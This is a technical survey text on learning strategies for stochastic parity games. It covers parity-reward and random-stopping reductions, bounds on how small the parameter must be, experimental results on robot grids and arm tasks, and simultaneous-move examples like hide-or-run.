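- For small enough ε, this strategy never takes an action that lowers the expected value of V at the next state, because such an action would also have a lower return than the best one. The adversary cannot lower the expected value of V either, since V(s) is already the minimum over the adversary's actions in s.
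- Against any pure memoryless adversary, play settles in a recurrent class. In a rejecting class the return is close to 0. But the strategy's return is never below the best worst-case return, which is close to V. For small enough ε, V must therefore be 0 throughout any rejecting class in which play can settle.
- The expected value of V where play settles is at least V(s₀). Rejecting classes contribute nothing to it, and V is at most 1 in accepting classes. The probability of settling in an accepting class is therefore at least V(s₀).

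No strategy can guarantee more than V(s₀), so this one is optimal. There are finitely many strategies, states and actions, so a single threshold for ε is enough. As before, an adversary with unlimited memory can do no more damage than the worst pure memoryless one. Hiding the controller's coin tosses from the adversary does not help the adversary either.

### Committing to one colour

When a task really needs many colours, play still ends up at the high levels of the multilevel game. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore add a shortcut that uses three colours, whatever the original number. The controller commits to an odd colour k. Smaller colours count as 0, k as 1 and larger colours as 2. The rewards and discount factors are those of the three-colour parity scheme, so each visit to k earns ε².

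The enlarged game has a copy of the original game for each odd colour. Play starts in the copy for colour 1. In the states it controls, the controller has extra actions that move play to the copy for a larger odd colour. Play can never return to an earlier copy.

For small ε, the returns in this game give a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. A play succeeds in the copy for colour k only if k recurs and no larger colour does, and every such play satisfies the parity condition. But some plays that satisfy the condition earn nothing in their copy, such as those where the controller has committed to colour 3 and the largest recurring colour is 1.

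An adversary that sees the commitment can exploit this. If it can decide which of two odd colours will recur, it picks the one the controller did not choose. The linked copies for Rabin conditions lost value in the same way. The controller loses nothing if it can guarantee reaching a part of the game where it can satisfy the condition and the adversary cannot change the largest recurring colour, because it can wait until then to commit.

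### Three versions of a small grid

The grid experiments appear in a 2023 preprint and in the 2024 journal article. A robot starts in the top left corner of a grid with three rows and five columns and moves one cell at a time. The adversary sees each intended move and can leave it alone, divert it to one chosen side with probability 0.2, or divert it to each side with probability 0.1.

The robot must never enter the danger zone. It must also eventually either stay in the workspace while it keeps visiting a charger and an assigned region, or stay at a charger. The automaton for this task has four states and five colours. Bozkurt and colleagues tested three versions of the grid, each requiring a different way of completing the task.

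The experiments compared the plain parity scheme, the multilevel game and the three-colour shortcut with an earlier random-stopping method by Hahn and colleagues, which turns the parity game into a reachability game. All learners used minimax-Q with ε = 0.01 and episodes of 1,000 steps, and the multilevel game used τ = 0.1. The results are averages over 10 runs.

The learners did not know the transition probabilities. The evaluators gave the full game, including those probabilities, to PRISM, a program that calculates exact probabilities in such models, to find the most damaging adversary for each learned strategy. The learning curves therefore show actual worst-case satisfaction probabilities, which are much better evidence than the learners' own value estimates, all the 2020 experiments provided.

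| Way to complete the task | Largest recurring colour | Plain parity scheme | Multilevel game | Three-colour shortcut | Random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at a charger outside the workspace | 3 | learned easily | nearly as good | nearly as good | poor |
| Stay at a charger inside the workspace | 1 | converged only after about 10⁸ steps | much faster than the plain scheme | fastest | not converged after 10⁹ steps |
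| Keep visiting a charger and the region | 3, or 1 if the adversary prefers | converging slowly | best | failed | failed |

The size of the rewards explains most of these results. In the first version, the plain scheme gives a reward of 10⁻⁴ at each step of colour 3, so extra levels can help little. In the second, it gives only 10⁻⁸ at each step of colour 1. Random stopping gives the same reward on average, but as a reward of 1 with probability 10⁻⁸, so even a learner that spent all of its 10⁹ steps at the charger could expect only about ten rewards.

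In the second version, the shortcut gives a reward of 10⁻⁴ per step. (The paper says in one place that the shortcut succeeds there by focusing on colour 3, but its list gives colour 1.) The multilevel game gives a reward of 10⁻² at level 2, but it is slightly slower than the shortcut because play sometimes rises to higher levels, where the reward for colour 1 is much smaller. If the robot passes through three states with larger colours on its way to the charger, the chance of at least one rise is 27%.

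In the third version, the robot has to head left whenever it is in the fourth column, because otherwise the adversary can eventually get it into the danger zone. If the adversary moves the robot to the charger at the bottom of the column and leaves it alone, the robot charges for ever and the largest recurring colour is 1. If the adversary keeps moving it out, the robot returns to visiting the other charger and the region, and the largest recurring colour is 3. The robot succeeds in both cases, but the shortcut failed because a controller that has committed to one of the colours gets no credit if the adversary chooses the other.

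These comparisons are limited because Bozkurt and colleagues report only one value of ε for the grids, so we cannot tell how each method would do at its best setting. The shaded bands around their curves cover only a quarter of the standard deviation, which makes the runs look more alike than they were. In the journal version, the step size again stops falling at 0.05, so the convergence theorem for minimax-Q does not cover these runs.

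### A longer journey

A 10 by 10 grid tests whether the methods can plan further ahead. The robot now moves without error. It can complete the task by repeatedly collecting garbage and delivering it to a bin within two steps, or by staying in a workspace where it keeps visiting a charger and an assigned region. It must also avoid a danger zone. The automaton has nine states and four colours.

At each step, the adversary can try to move the garbage or the danger zone, and succeeds with probability 0.1. It will eventually move the garbage three steps away from the bin, so the first option fails. Under the second option, a robot that starts at the top crosses a row where the adversary may move the danger zone into its path. The best worst-case probability is 0.9 from the top of the grid and 1 from the bottom.

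When the robot started in the top left corner, the multilevel learner found a nearly optimal strategy, and the plain scheme reached a probability of about 0.5. The other two methods learned nothing useful. From the bottom left corner, the multilevel learner was again the fastest. From the charger in the bottom right corner, the plain scheme learned faster than the multilevel learner but had trouble settling on an optimal strategy. The three-colour shortcut needed about 10⁸ steps from either bottom corner. Random stopping never produced a strategy with a positive worst-case probability.

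### Continuous positions and a robot arm

The journal article also tests the small grid with a robot whose position can vary continuously. Neural networks replace the table of Q-values. With ε at 0.25 and five colours, the largest discount factor is about 0.999, so the plain scheme no longer has the problem that the multilevel game was designed to solve, and the methods differ less. In the first two versions of the grid, all three methods by Bozkurt and colleagues converged after about 10⁶ steps, and random stopping took about 10⁷. In the third version, the multilevel game was still the best, the plain scheme came close to an optimal strategy, and the shortcut did worst.

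Bozkurt and colleagues tested the multilevel game on a simulated robot arm in their 2023 preprint. The arm must keep returning to a green ball and a blue ball, eventually stay inside the smallest box that contains them, and never touch a red ball. Before the arm starts, the adversary puts the red ball in one of five random positions. They report that the learner found reasonable strategies after about 0.7 million steps and nearly optimal ones after about 1.4 million, averaged over 10 runs.

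This is weaker evidence than the grid results because the success rates are estimates from simulation. Each rate was estimated from 100 episodes of 200 steps, which gives a standard error of 3 percentage points if the true rate is 0.9. An episode counted as a success if the arm reached both balls at least five times after step 100 without hitting the red one. Passing this test does not show that the arm would continue for ever. The adversary may also have been too weak. In training, it chose the position that was worst for the arm under the learner's own value estimates, so an error in those estimates could have led it to miss the most damaging position.

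The journal article replaces this experiment with two other arm tasks, a hand-designed adversary and 1,000 evaluation episodes for each estimate. The adversary tries to move the red ball once, before the arm starts, and succeeds with probability 0.1. In the first task, a successful move puts the red ball on one of the two targets, so the arm can no longer complete the task. In the other 90% of episodes, the adversary does not interfere. The experiment is therefore a better test of learning from a formula in a continuous space than of resisting an adversary.

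The multilevel game learned fastest in both tasks. In the first task, the plain scheme learned nothing reasonable, while random stopping became nearly optimal after more than a million steps. In the second, the plain scheme was second best and random stopping was last. The success of random stopping in the first task contradicts the preprint's claim that its rare rewards prevent learning with neural networks. The rewards are less rare at ε = 0.25, where, with four colours, a visit to colour 1 has a stopping probability of about 1.6%.

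### Later methods

Since then, researchers have applied temporal-logic rewards to harder robots, but without an adversary. In *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) replace yes-or-no labels with probabilities. A label such as "torso above the safe height" becomes gradually more probable as the torso rises, and the automaton's state becomes a list of probabilities. The reward then varies smoothly with the robot's actions. The learner improves its strategy using a differentiable simulator, which also calculates how a small change in an action would affect the outcome.

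Using SHAC and AHAC, two existing algorithms that use the simulator's derivatives, the method reached returns above 0.8 within 20 million steps on both a simulated cart with a hinged pole and a one-legged hopping robot. PPO, a standard algorithm that does not use these derivatives, needed 100 million steps to converge on the hopping robot. Replacing the smooth rewards with ordinary yes-or-no rewards sharply reduced the performance of SHAC and AHAC in every environment, so the smooth rewards were responsible for most of the improvement. The method does not carry over directly to games, because it relies on nondeterministic automata, which can allow more than one next state for the same input.

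*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) uses no automaton and outperforms automaton-based methods on LTL tasks. Its learner also learned a task that requires some number of a's followed by exactly the same number of b's. No finite automaton can check this, because it would have to count without limit.

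## Random stopping, and how small the parameter must be

Random stopping converts any parity game into a reachability game, in which the controller only has to reach a target state. For every ε, the converted game has the same optimal strategies as the game with parity rewards, so the two methods need equally small values of ε. Values of ε that are provably small enough for every game are far too small for any experiment, but much larger ones often work.

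### Two sinks

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Parity Games* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) adds two states to the game, a winning sink and a losing sink, which play never leaves. After each step of colour c, the game stops with probability ε^(κ−c), where κ is again the number of colours. When it stops, it moves to the winning sink if c is odd and to the losing sink if c is even. If it does not stop, play continues as in the original game. The controller tries to reach the winning sink. A learner can apply this rule knowing only the colour of the current step, not the transition probabilities.

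Every play stops with probability 1, whatever the players do, because even a step of colour 0 stops it with probability ε^κ. The expected length is at most 1/ε^κ steps, which is a million for three colours and ε = 0.01.

The chance of stopping acts as a discount factor, so the Bellman equations have only one solution. Minimax-Q therefore converges even though the learner receives an undiscounted reward of 1 for reaching the winning sink.

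### Why the right sink becomes certain

Suppose both players use pure memoryless strategies and play has settled in a recurrent class. Let pⱼ be the stopping probability in state j, and let Nᵢⱼ be the expected number of visits to j before play stops, starting from i. The probability of ending in the winning sink is the sum of Nᵢⱼ pⱼ over the states j of odd colour. The same sum over the states of even colour is the probability of ending in the losing sink.

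As ε tends to 0, play goes round the class more and more times before it stops, so the numbers Nᵢⱼ grow without limit. But the ratio of visits to j and visits to k tends to the ratio of the shares of time that play would spend in those states if it never stopped. These shares are all positive, so for small ε the stopping probabilities decide which sink is more likely. The largest colour has the lowest power of ε, so the ratio of the stops it causes to all stops of the opposite kind grows without limit as ε tends to 0. Since the probabilities of the two sinks add up to 1, the probability of the sink that matches the largest colour tends to 1.

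Hahn and colleagues work this out for a class of two states. In the state of colour 2, play stays put with probability m₀, and in the state of colour 1 it stays put with probability m₁. Otherwise it moves to the other state. Starting from colour 2, the probability of the winning sink is

ε(1 − ε)(1 − m₀) / [1 − m₁ + ε(1 − m₀) − ε²(1 − m₀ − m₁)].

If play always changes state, this is the cycle of the charging robot against the alternating adversary. The formula becomes ε(1 − ε)/(1 + ε − ε²), which is also the return under parity rewards from the state of colour 2. At ε = 0.01 it is about 0.0098, close to the correct limit of 0. But if m₁ = 0.99, play stays in colour 1 for 100 steps at a time on average, and the probability is 0.495 at the same ε. The limit is still 0, but when the shares of time are uneven, ε must be smaller before the probability gets close to it.

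As under parity rewards, the probability that play stops before reaching a recurrent class is at most ε times the expected number of steps to reach one. Hahn and colleagues give this product as a bound on the whole difference between the winning probability and the satisfaction probability. But a bound on the whole difference must also include the error inside the class, which was 0.495 in the last example.

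### Exchanging the limit with the maximum and minimum

These limits hold for a fixed pair of strategies, but the worst-case value is a maximum of minima over all strategies. The order in which we take a limit and a maximum can change the result. For example, nε/(1 + nε) tends to 0 as ε tends to 0 for each fixed n, but its supremum over all n is 1 for each fixed ε > 0.

This problem does not arise with finitely many quantities, because if each of them converges, so do their minimum and maximum. Parity games and reachability games both have pure memoryless optimal strategies, so Hahn and colleagues can restrict the comparison to a finite set. They first fix a pure memoryless controller. In either game, one of the finitely many pure memoryless adversaries minimises the controller's probability of winning, so the controller's worst-case probability of reaching the winning sink tends to its worst-case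 satisfaction probability. They then take the maximum over the finitely many pure memoryless controllers, which include an optimal one in each game. The value of the stopping game therefore tends to the value of the parity game. As with parity rewards, optimal strategies also carry over from the stopping game to the parity game when the parameter is below some positive threshold.

### The same equation as parity rewards

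Let W(s) be the worst-case probability of ending in the winning sink from state s, and let p be the stopping probability there. If s has an odd colour and belongs to the controller, then

W(s) = p + (1 − p) max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) W(s′).

If the colour is even, the first term is missing, and if the adversary owns s, a minimum replaces the maximum. Under parity rewards, an odd-coloured state pays p and has discount factor 1 − p, while an even-coloured state pays nothing and has the same discount factor. The Bellman equations for the return V(s) are therefore exactly these, with V in place of W. They have only one solution, so W equals V for every ε, and the same strategies are optimal. (Hahn and colleagues attach colours to actions and not to states. The equations still agree if the reward and the discount factor depend on the action in the same way.)

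Random stopping learned slowly on the grids because the learner sees a reward less often than with the other method. To estimate a stopping probability p with a standard error of 10% of p by counting stops, a learner needs about 100/p visits, or a million if p is 10⁻⁴. Random stopping has the practical advantage that episodes end by themselves. Hahn and colleagues ran each episode until it reached a sink, whereas Bozkurt and colleagues had to cut theirs off after 1,000 steps.

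### Fourteen games

Hahn and colleagues tested random stopping with minimax-Q on 14 games with 6 to 99,241 states. They tuned the settings separately for each game, ran each experiment three times and averaged the results. They then fixed the learned controller and calculated its exact worst-case probability with the program Mungojerrie. Four of the games show the range of results.

| Game | States | ε | Best possible probability | Learner's estimate | Probability achieved | Time (seconds) |
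|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin sequences | 1,745 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Sharing a resource | 30 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 4.43 |
| Difference of two numbers | 99,241 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 12.23 |
| Two robots on a grid | 45,784 | 0.003 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 1,031 |

In the coin game, each player picks a sequence of three heads or tails, and the player whose sequence comes up first wins. In the resource game, the controller decides which of two clients may use a resource and must ensure that one of them never waits forever. In the difference game, the controller chooses digits and the adversary assigns them to places in two two-digit numbers. The controller succeeds if the first number exceeds the second by at least 40.

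The difference game shows why an estimate can be too low even when the strategy is perfect. Choosing and placing its four digits takes eight moves. If all eight have colour 0, each sends play to the losing sink with probability ε² = 0.01, so play avoids the sink on all eight with probability 0.99⁸, or about 0.92, which matches the learner's estimate.

In 12 of the 14 games, the learned strategy achieved the best possible probability. It achieved 0.86 in a variant of cops and robbers, where the best possible was 13/15, or about 0.867, and 0.94 in the robot game, where the best possible was 1. The learner's estimate in the robot game was 1, so only the exact calculation showed the shortfall. That game also used the smallest ε and took 76 times as long as the next slowest.

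These results support using moderate values such as 0.05 in simple tasks. They provide little evidence about tasks with many colours, because 12 of the games have only two. In those games every stopping probability is at least ε².

### A shortcut for a controller without an opponent

High powers of ε slow learning down, so Hahn and colleagues propose another construction for a controller who plays alone. It uses only ε itself and a small tracker that runs alongside the game. The tracker begins in a waiting state. At each step, it leaves that state with probability ε and moves to a state for the current pair of colours (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). In the state for 2 and 3, the tracker ignores colours 0, 1 and 2. If colour 3 occurs, the controller wins with probability ε. If a larger colour occurs, the tracker moves up to the state for that colour's pair.

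When ε is small, play has usually settled in a recurrent class before the tracker leaves its waiting state. The tracker then almost always moves up to the pair containing the largest recurring colour before the controller can win by mistake. From there, the controller wins with probability 1 if that colour is odd and never wins if it is even.

An adversary can defeat the tracker. Suppose the adversary owns both states of a game. In the starting state, it can either stay, with colour 3, or move to the other state, with colour 2. Every step after the move has colour 1. The largest recurring colour is 3 or 1, so the controller satisfies the parity condition with certainty. But the adversary can stay until the tracker reaches the state for 2 and 3, and then move. If the controller has not already won by then, the tracker ignores colour 1 from then on and the controller loses. The linked copies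 for Rabin conditions failed for a similar reason.

In tests without an adversary, the tracker was faster than ordinary random stopping on four of five tasks and about as fast on the fifth. With six colours, learning took 14 seconds with the tracker and 58 with ordinary random stopping. On a task with three colours, the tracker took 33 seconds and ordinary random stopping took more than 2,000. Both methods found an optimal strategy for that task fairly easily, but Hahn and colleagues also required the estimated probability to be within 10% of the true one, so they had to use a small ε. Estimating the value accurately can therefore require a much smaller ε than finding an optimal strategy.

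### A detour through 20 states

Even an optimal strategy can require a small ε. Suppose a controller must choose between two routes. One leads directly to a lottery with a 0.5 chance of success. The other passes through 20 states of the top colour, which is even, and then reaches a lottery with a 0.6 chance. Success means staying for ever in a state of odd colour, and failure means staying for ever in a state of even colour. The controller should take the second route because it has the higher satisfaction probability.

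Each of the 20 states sends play to the losing sink with probability ε, so the detour scores only 0.6 × (1 − ε)²⁰. At ε = 0.01 this is 0.491, and a learner that finds the optimum of the stopping game takes the direct route. The stopping game ranks the two routes correctly only if (1 − ε)²⁰ > 5/6, which requires ε below about 0.0091. Parity rewards give the same scores, so they lead to the same mistake.

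The error can also overstate the value of a detour. If the top colour were odd, each stop on the way would count as a success. A detour to a lottery with a 0.4 chance would then score 0.509 at ε = 0.01, higher than the direct route.

The threshold depends on the difference between the two lotteries and on the time that the detour takes.

| Detour | Chance of success at the end | ε must be below |
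|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.6 | 0.0091 |
| 200 steps | 0.6 | 0.00091 |
| 20 steps | 0.501 | 0.00010 |
| 20 states, with a fair coin in each: heads moves on, tails returns to the first | 0.6 | 0.000000095 |

The last detour has no more states than the first, but getting through it requires 20 heads in a row, which takes an average of 2²¹ − 2 tosses, or about 2.1 million. A game with few states can therefore require a very small ε.

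### The smallest gap between two probabilities

A threshold that works for every game must allow for the smallest difference d between two distinct satisfaction probabilities. In *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, Berthon, Katoen and Zhou derive a lower bound on d for games with n states, where the next state is chosen at random in some states and by a player in the others. (A game in which each action has a random outcome fits this form if we add a state for each action.) Every transition probability is a fraction with a denominator of at most M.

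Fix a pure memoryless strategy for each player, and let xᵢ be the probability of reaching an accepting class from state i. It is 1 inside an accepting class and 0 in states that cannot reach one. Each of the remaining states gives an equation

xᵢ = Σ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ,

where the sum runs over the remaining states and bᵢ is the probability of entering an accepting class at the next step. There are s equations with s unknowns, and s is less than n because at least one state lies in a recurrent class. The bound follows in three steps.

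1. Each equation contains at most s + 1 fractions. Multiplying the equation by all their denominators turns its coefficients into whole numbers of size at most M^(s+1).
2. Cramer's rule, a formula for solving linear equations, expresses each xᵢ as a quotient of two determinants. A determinant with s rows is a sum of s! products of s entries each, with plus or minus signs. Its size is therefore at most s! M^(s(s+1)), which is less than n! M^(n²).
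3. Every satisfaction probability is thus a fraction with a denominator below D = n! M^(n²). Two different fractions with denominators q and q′ differ by at least 1/(qq′), so

d > 1/D² = 1/((n!)² M^(2n²)).

For n = 3 and M = 2, D is 3,072 and the bound is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, but the actual gap in such a game is at least 1/2. A probability strictly between 0 and 1 requires an accepting class, a rejecting class and a state outside both, which uses all three states. With fair coins, that probability must then be 1/2.

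Much of the difference comes from how the proof removes the fractions. If all the probabilities out of a state have M as a common denominator, multiplying that state's equation by M is enough. The absolute values of its coefficients on the unknowns then sum to at most 2M, so the determinant in the denominator is at most (2M)^s. Whenever a probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, s is at most n − 2, which gives a gap of at least 1/(2M)^(2(n−2)). For the three-state game, this bound is 1/16.

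### Explicit thresholds

The gap determines how much error the stopping game can tolerate. Berthon and colleagues allow at most d/4 for the probability that play stops before it reaches a recurrent class. Let δ be the smallest positive transition probability, which they assume to be at most 1/2. Play is slowest when it needs n lucky moves of probability δ in a row and every failure sends it back to the start, like the detour with the coins. Even then, it needs fewer than 2/δⁿ steps on average. If a₀ is the stopping probability for the most important colour, the probability of an early stop is less than 2a₀/δⁿ. This is at most d/4 if

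a₀ ≤ δⁿ / (8 (n!)² M^(2n²)).

Another condition is necessary inside the recurrent classes. There, a similar chain of lucky moves can make the most important colour exponentially rarer than the others. Each colour must therefore stop play much less often than the next more important one. If aᵢ and aᵢ₊₁ are the stopping probabilities for two neighbouring colours in order of importance, it is enough that

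aᵢ₊₁/aᵢ ≤ δⁿ(1 − δ) / (8 (n!)² M^(2n²) + 1).

When both conditions hold, every optimal strategy in the stopping game is also optimal for the parity condition. (In this version of the construction, play may stop as it enters a state and not as it leaves. That changes the winning probabilities but not which strategies are best.)

For n = 3, M = 2 and δ = 1/2, the limit on a₀ is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, and the limit on the ratios is about 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the scheme of Hahn and colleagues, the top colour stops play with probability ε, and the ratio between neighbouring colours is also ε, so any ε below 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ meets both limits. With three colours, a step of colour 0 would then stop play with probability below 10⁻²⁷.

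The game with the 20-step detour shows how much stricter than necessary the thresholds can be. It has 25 states, including the initial choice, the two lotteries and the two final states, with M = 5 and δ = 0.4. The limit on a₀ is about 10⁻⁹³⁵, although any ε below 0.009 is small enough. Double-precision arithmetic cannot represent such a small number, since its smallest positive value is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. Berthon and colleagues doubt that the reduction will be efficient in practice, and they leave open how far the conditions can be relaxed.

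The stopping probabilities can be much larger in games without chance. *A reduction from parity games to simple stochastic games* (Chatterjee and Fijalkow, 2011) introduced the construction for these games with two requirements. The stopping probabilities of all states must add up to at most 1/6. For each state, the stopping probabilities of the less important states of odd colour must add up to at most 2/3 of that state's own, and the same bound applies to the less important states of even colour.

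When both players use pure memoryless strategies in a game without chance, play follows a path into a cycle and visits each state of the cycle once per round. With probability at least 5/6, play reaches the most important state of the cycle before stopping. From then on, the odds of stopping in the right sink rather than the wrong one are better than 3 to 2, so play ends in the right sink with probability above 3/5. Since 5/6 × 3/5 = 1/2, the controller reaches the winning sink with probability above 1/2 if it wins the parity game and below 1/2 if it loses. This comparison is enough because the value of a parity game without chance is always 0 or 1. With chance moves, play may visit an unimportant state exponentially more often than an important one, and these stopping probabilities are no longer small enough.

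### Why tiny probabilities still give a fast conversion

A program that knows the game can write down a probability of 10⁻⁹³⁵ in about 3,100 binary digits, although a learner that had to wait for an event that unlikely would never see it. The number of digits in (n!)² M^(2n²) grows roughly as n² log M. Berthon and colleagues use successive powers of one small number for the colours, so the less important colours need proportionally more digits. They show that the whole converted game takes O(n⁵ log M) bits. The conversion therefore runs in polynomial time, even though some of the probabilities are exponentially small.

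Any algorithm for reachability games can thus solve stochastic parity games with only a polynomial increase in the size of the input. Anne Condon proved that deciding whether the worst-case probability in a reachability game is at least some number q is in both NP and coNP, which means that "yes" and "no" answers both have short proofs. As in Rabin games with one pair, the proof is a pure memoryless strategy for one of the players. Once we fix that strategy, linear programming finds the other player's best reply in polynomial time. Berthon and colleagues use the conversion to recover the known result that the same problem for stochastic parity games is in both classes.

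Rabin games are NP-complete, but a problem in both NP and coNP cannot be NP-complete unless the two classes are equal. Stochastic parity games are in both, so they are probably easier than Rabin games. Chatterjee and Fijalkow strengthen this result by showing that each answer has exactly one proof of a certain kind. This is plausible because the Bellman equations of a stopping game have a single solution, which can serve as the proof.

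*Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility* (2024) describes how binary search can find the value of a stopping game using an algorithm that only decides whether such a game is worth at least 1/2. To test a threshold q above 1/2, we add an opening lottery that starts the original game with probability 1/(2q) and otherwise makes the controller lose. The new game is worth at least 1/2 exactly when the original is worth at least q. For q below 1/2, a similar lottery lets the controller win at once with a suitable probability.

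None of this gives a polynomial-time algorithm. According to Berthon and colleagues, a randomised algorithm by Chatterjee and Henzinger solves stochastic parity games with n states and κ colours in expected time 2^(O(√(κn log n))). For parity games without chance, the preprint *Attractors Is All You Need* (2025) proposes a polynomial-time algorithm, but according to the 2026 paper on sure-almost-sure parity games, none is yet known. A polynomial-time algorithm for games without chance would not by itself settle the stochastic case.

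### Thresholds for ordinary discounting

Related work studies how close to 1 the discount factor γ must be when the objective is the ordinary discounted sum of rewards, with the same γ in every state. The Blackwell threshold of a game is the smallest number such that, for any γ above it, every optimal pair of strategies remains optimal for all larger discount factors. Strategies that are optimal above this threshold also have the best long-run average reward, but they may not have the best satisfaction probability. For example, the patrolling robot preferred the risky door at every γ close to 1.

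Two recent papers bound this threshold for games with n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities with common denominator M. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games*, prove that γ is large enough if

1 − γ < 2^(⌊2n/3⌋−2) / [n W (2M)^(2n−1) C(2n−1, ⌊2n/3⌋)].

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects from a, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, replace this condition with a weaker one:

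(1 − γ)/γ < 1 / [4 W M^(n−1) C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋)].

For n = 3, M = 2 and W = 1, the 2025 bound requires 1 − γ to be below 1/30,720, and the 2026 bound requires it to be below 1/97. Value iteration would need about 71,000 rounds to guarantee a tenfold reduction in error at the 2025 bound, but only about 220 at the 2026 bound.

Both proofs use the discount factors at which two strategies swap places in the ranking, which are roots of polynomials with integer coefficients. Gaubert and colleagues compare all pairs of strategies, which gives polynomials of degree up to 2n − 1. Allamigeon and colleagues compare only strategies that differ in a single state, which is enough because a strategy is optimal exactly when no change in a single state improves it. Their polynomials have degree at most n − 1 and much smaller coefficients. By a rule due to Cauchy, no positive root is smaller than 1/(2H), where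 H is the size of the largest coefficient, and this gives the 2026 bound directly. The 2026 paper also corrects another bound in the 2025 paper, which relied on a published theorem that lacked a necessary condition.

The oldest bound in their comparison, by Andersson and Miltersen (2009), contains the same factor (n!)² M^(2n²) as the parity thresholds. With Cauchy's rule, it would require 1 − γ to be below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the three-state example. A similarly careful analysis might give parity thresholds that shrink less drastically as the game grows, but the newer discounting bounds do not apply to them directly, because parity rewards need a different discount factor for each colour, whereas the Blackwell threshold concerns one common factor.

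Some exponential dependence on the number of states is unavoidable for ordinary discounting. Allamigeon and colleagues describe a one-player game in which the controller can wait for ever without reward or repeatedly collect a reward of 2W − 1. Each time it collects, play moves with probability 1/M to a chain of states. Each state in the chain leads to the next with probability 1/M and otherwise back to the start. The chain ends in a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every step from then on. Under heavy discounting the controller does best to collect, and waiting becomes better only once (1 − γ)/γ falls below a threshold that is at most 1/((2W − 1)M^(n−1)). With 21 states, M = 2 and W = 1, 1 − γ must be below about one in a million. The factor M^(n−1) in the 2026 bound is therefore necessary, and only the binomial coefficient might be improved. Without chance moves, M is 1 and this example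 no longer forces γ close to 1. For that case, Allamigeon and colleagues construct other games in which 1/(1 − γ) must still grow faster than any polynomial in n.

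## Simultaneous moves: when the values carry over and the strategies do not

All these guarantees depend on the players taking turns. When both choose at once, Shapley's theorem still provides memoryless optimal strategies for discounted returns, but these strategies may have to be randomised. The controller can now give each action any probability, so it has infinitely many memoryless strategies, and the finite-gap argument no longer applies.

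### Hide or run

Kumar and Shiau introduced the standard example in 1981, according to *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*. The controller is hiding behind a bush and wants to get home dry, and the adversary has a single snowball. In each round, both players choose their moves simultaneously.

| | Adversary throws | Adversary waits |
|---|---|---|
| Controller runs | controller loses | controller wins |
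| Controller hides | controller wins | another round |

Let a win be worth 1, discount each repeat by γ, and write v for the value of the game. A controller who runs with probability p expects 1 − p if the adversary throws and p + (1 − p)γv if it waits. The first amount falls as p rises and the second grows, so the best p makes them equal. Then v = 1 − p, and putting p = 1 − v into the second expression gives

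v = 1/(2 − γv), and so v = (1 − √(1 − γ))/γ.

The second formula simplifies to 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)). The last column of the table gives the worst-case probability of winning if the controller uses the same strategy without discounting.

| γ | Probability of running | Best worst-case return | Guarantee without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
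| 0.9999 | 0.0099 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| limit | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To find the guarantees, Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, suppose that the adversary throws with probability x in every round. The controller then wins with probability

1 − xp/(p + x(1 − p)).

This is smallest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − p. The adversary's best reply is therefore to throw at once, and a controller who rarely runs still wins with probability close to 1. But if p is exactly 0, the adversary can wait for ever and the controller never gets home.

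Without discounting, the worst-case value is 1, but no strategy attains it. If the controller never runs, the adversary never throws. Otherwise, the adversary waits to throw until the first round in which the controller might run. The controller does have near-optimal strategies: for any margin greater than zero, some strategy guarantees a result within that margin of the value.

### Where the argument breaks

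For any fixed pair of memoryless strategies, the return still tends to the probability of winning as γ tends to 1. If the controller runs with probability p and the adversary always waits, the controller wins with certainty, and its return is p/(1 − (1 − p)γ), which tends to 1. But the return is close to 1 only when 1 − γ is small compared with p. For example, it is 0.0099 when p = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99.

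In a turn-based game, we could take the smallest of finitely many thresholds. Here each p has its own threshold, and the thresholds shrink to zero as p does. The guarantees 1 − p also fill the whole interval between 0 and 1, so there is no smallest gap between them. As γ rises, the optimal p keeps falling, roughly in proportion to √(1 − γ), so the optimal strategy never stops changing.

A learner that fixes γ at 0.9999 still gets a strategy that wins this game with probability at least 0.990. Halving the gap between this guarantee and 1 requires cutting 1 − γ to about a quarter of its value.

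*Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012) proves that the controller has memoryless near-optimal strategies in every finite simultaneous game where it only has to reach a target. *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* (2021) adds that a controller who has an optimal strategy also has a memoryless one. Kiefer and colleagues give a simpler proof that also covers controllers with infinitely many actions.

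Whether an optimal strategy exists depends on the details of the game. In *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025) change the game by making the ground slippery. If the controller runs while the adversary waits, it gets home, stays where it is, or falls and gets wet, each with probability 1/3. The value is now 0.5, because the controller wins with probability at most 1/2 against an adversary who always waits. They state that no strategy attains 0.5, but running with probability 1/4 in every round does attain it. The controller then wins with probability 3/4 if the adversary throws at once and 1/2 if it always waits, and no other reply brings the probability below 1/2.

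In the original game, the adversary can do slightly better than the value suggests. *Beyond Optimality* (Asadi, Brice and Henzinger, 2026) describes an adversary who keeps every controller's probability of winning strictly below 1, although some controllers get arbitrarily close. One such adversary secretly tosses a coin before the game. After heads it never throws, and after tails it throws with probability 1/2 in each round. A controller who always hides wins only after tails, so with probability 1/2. One who hides for n rounds and then runs wins with probability 1 − 2^(−n−2).

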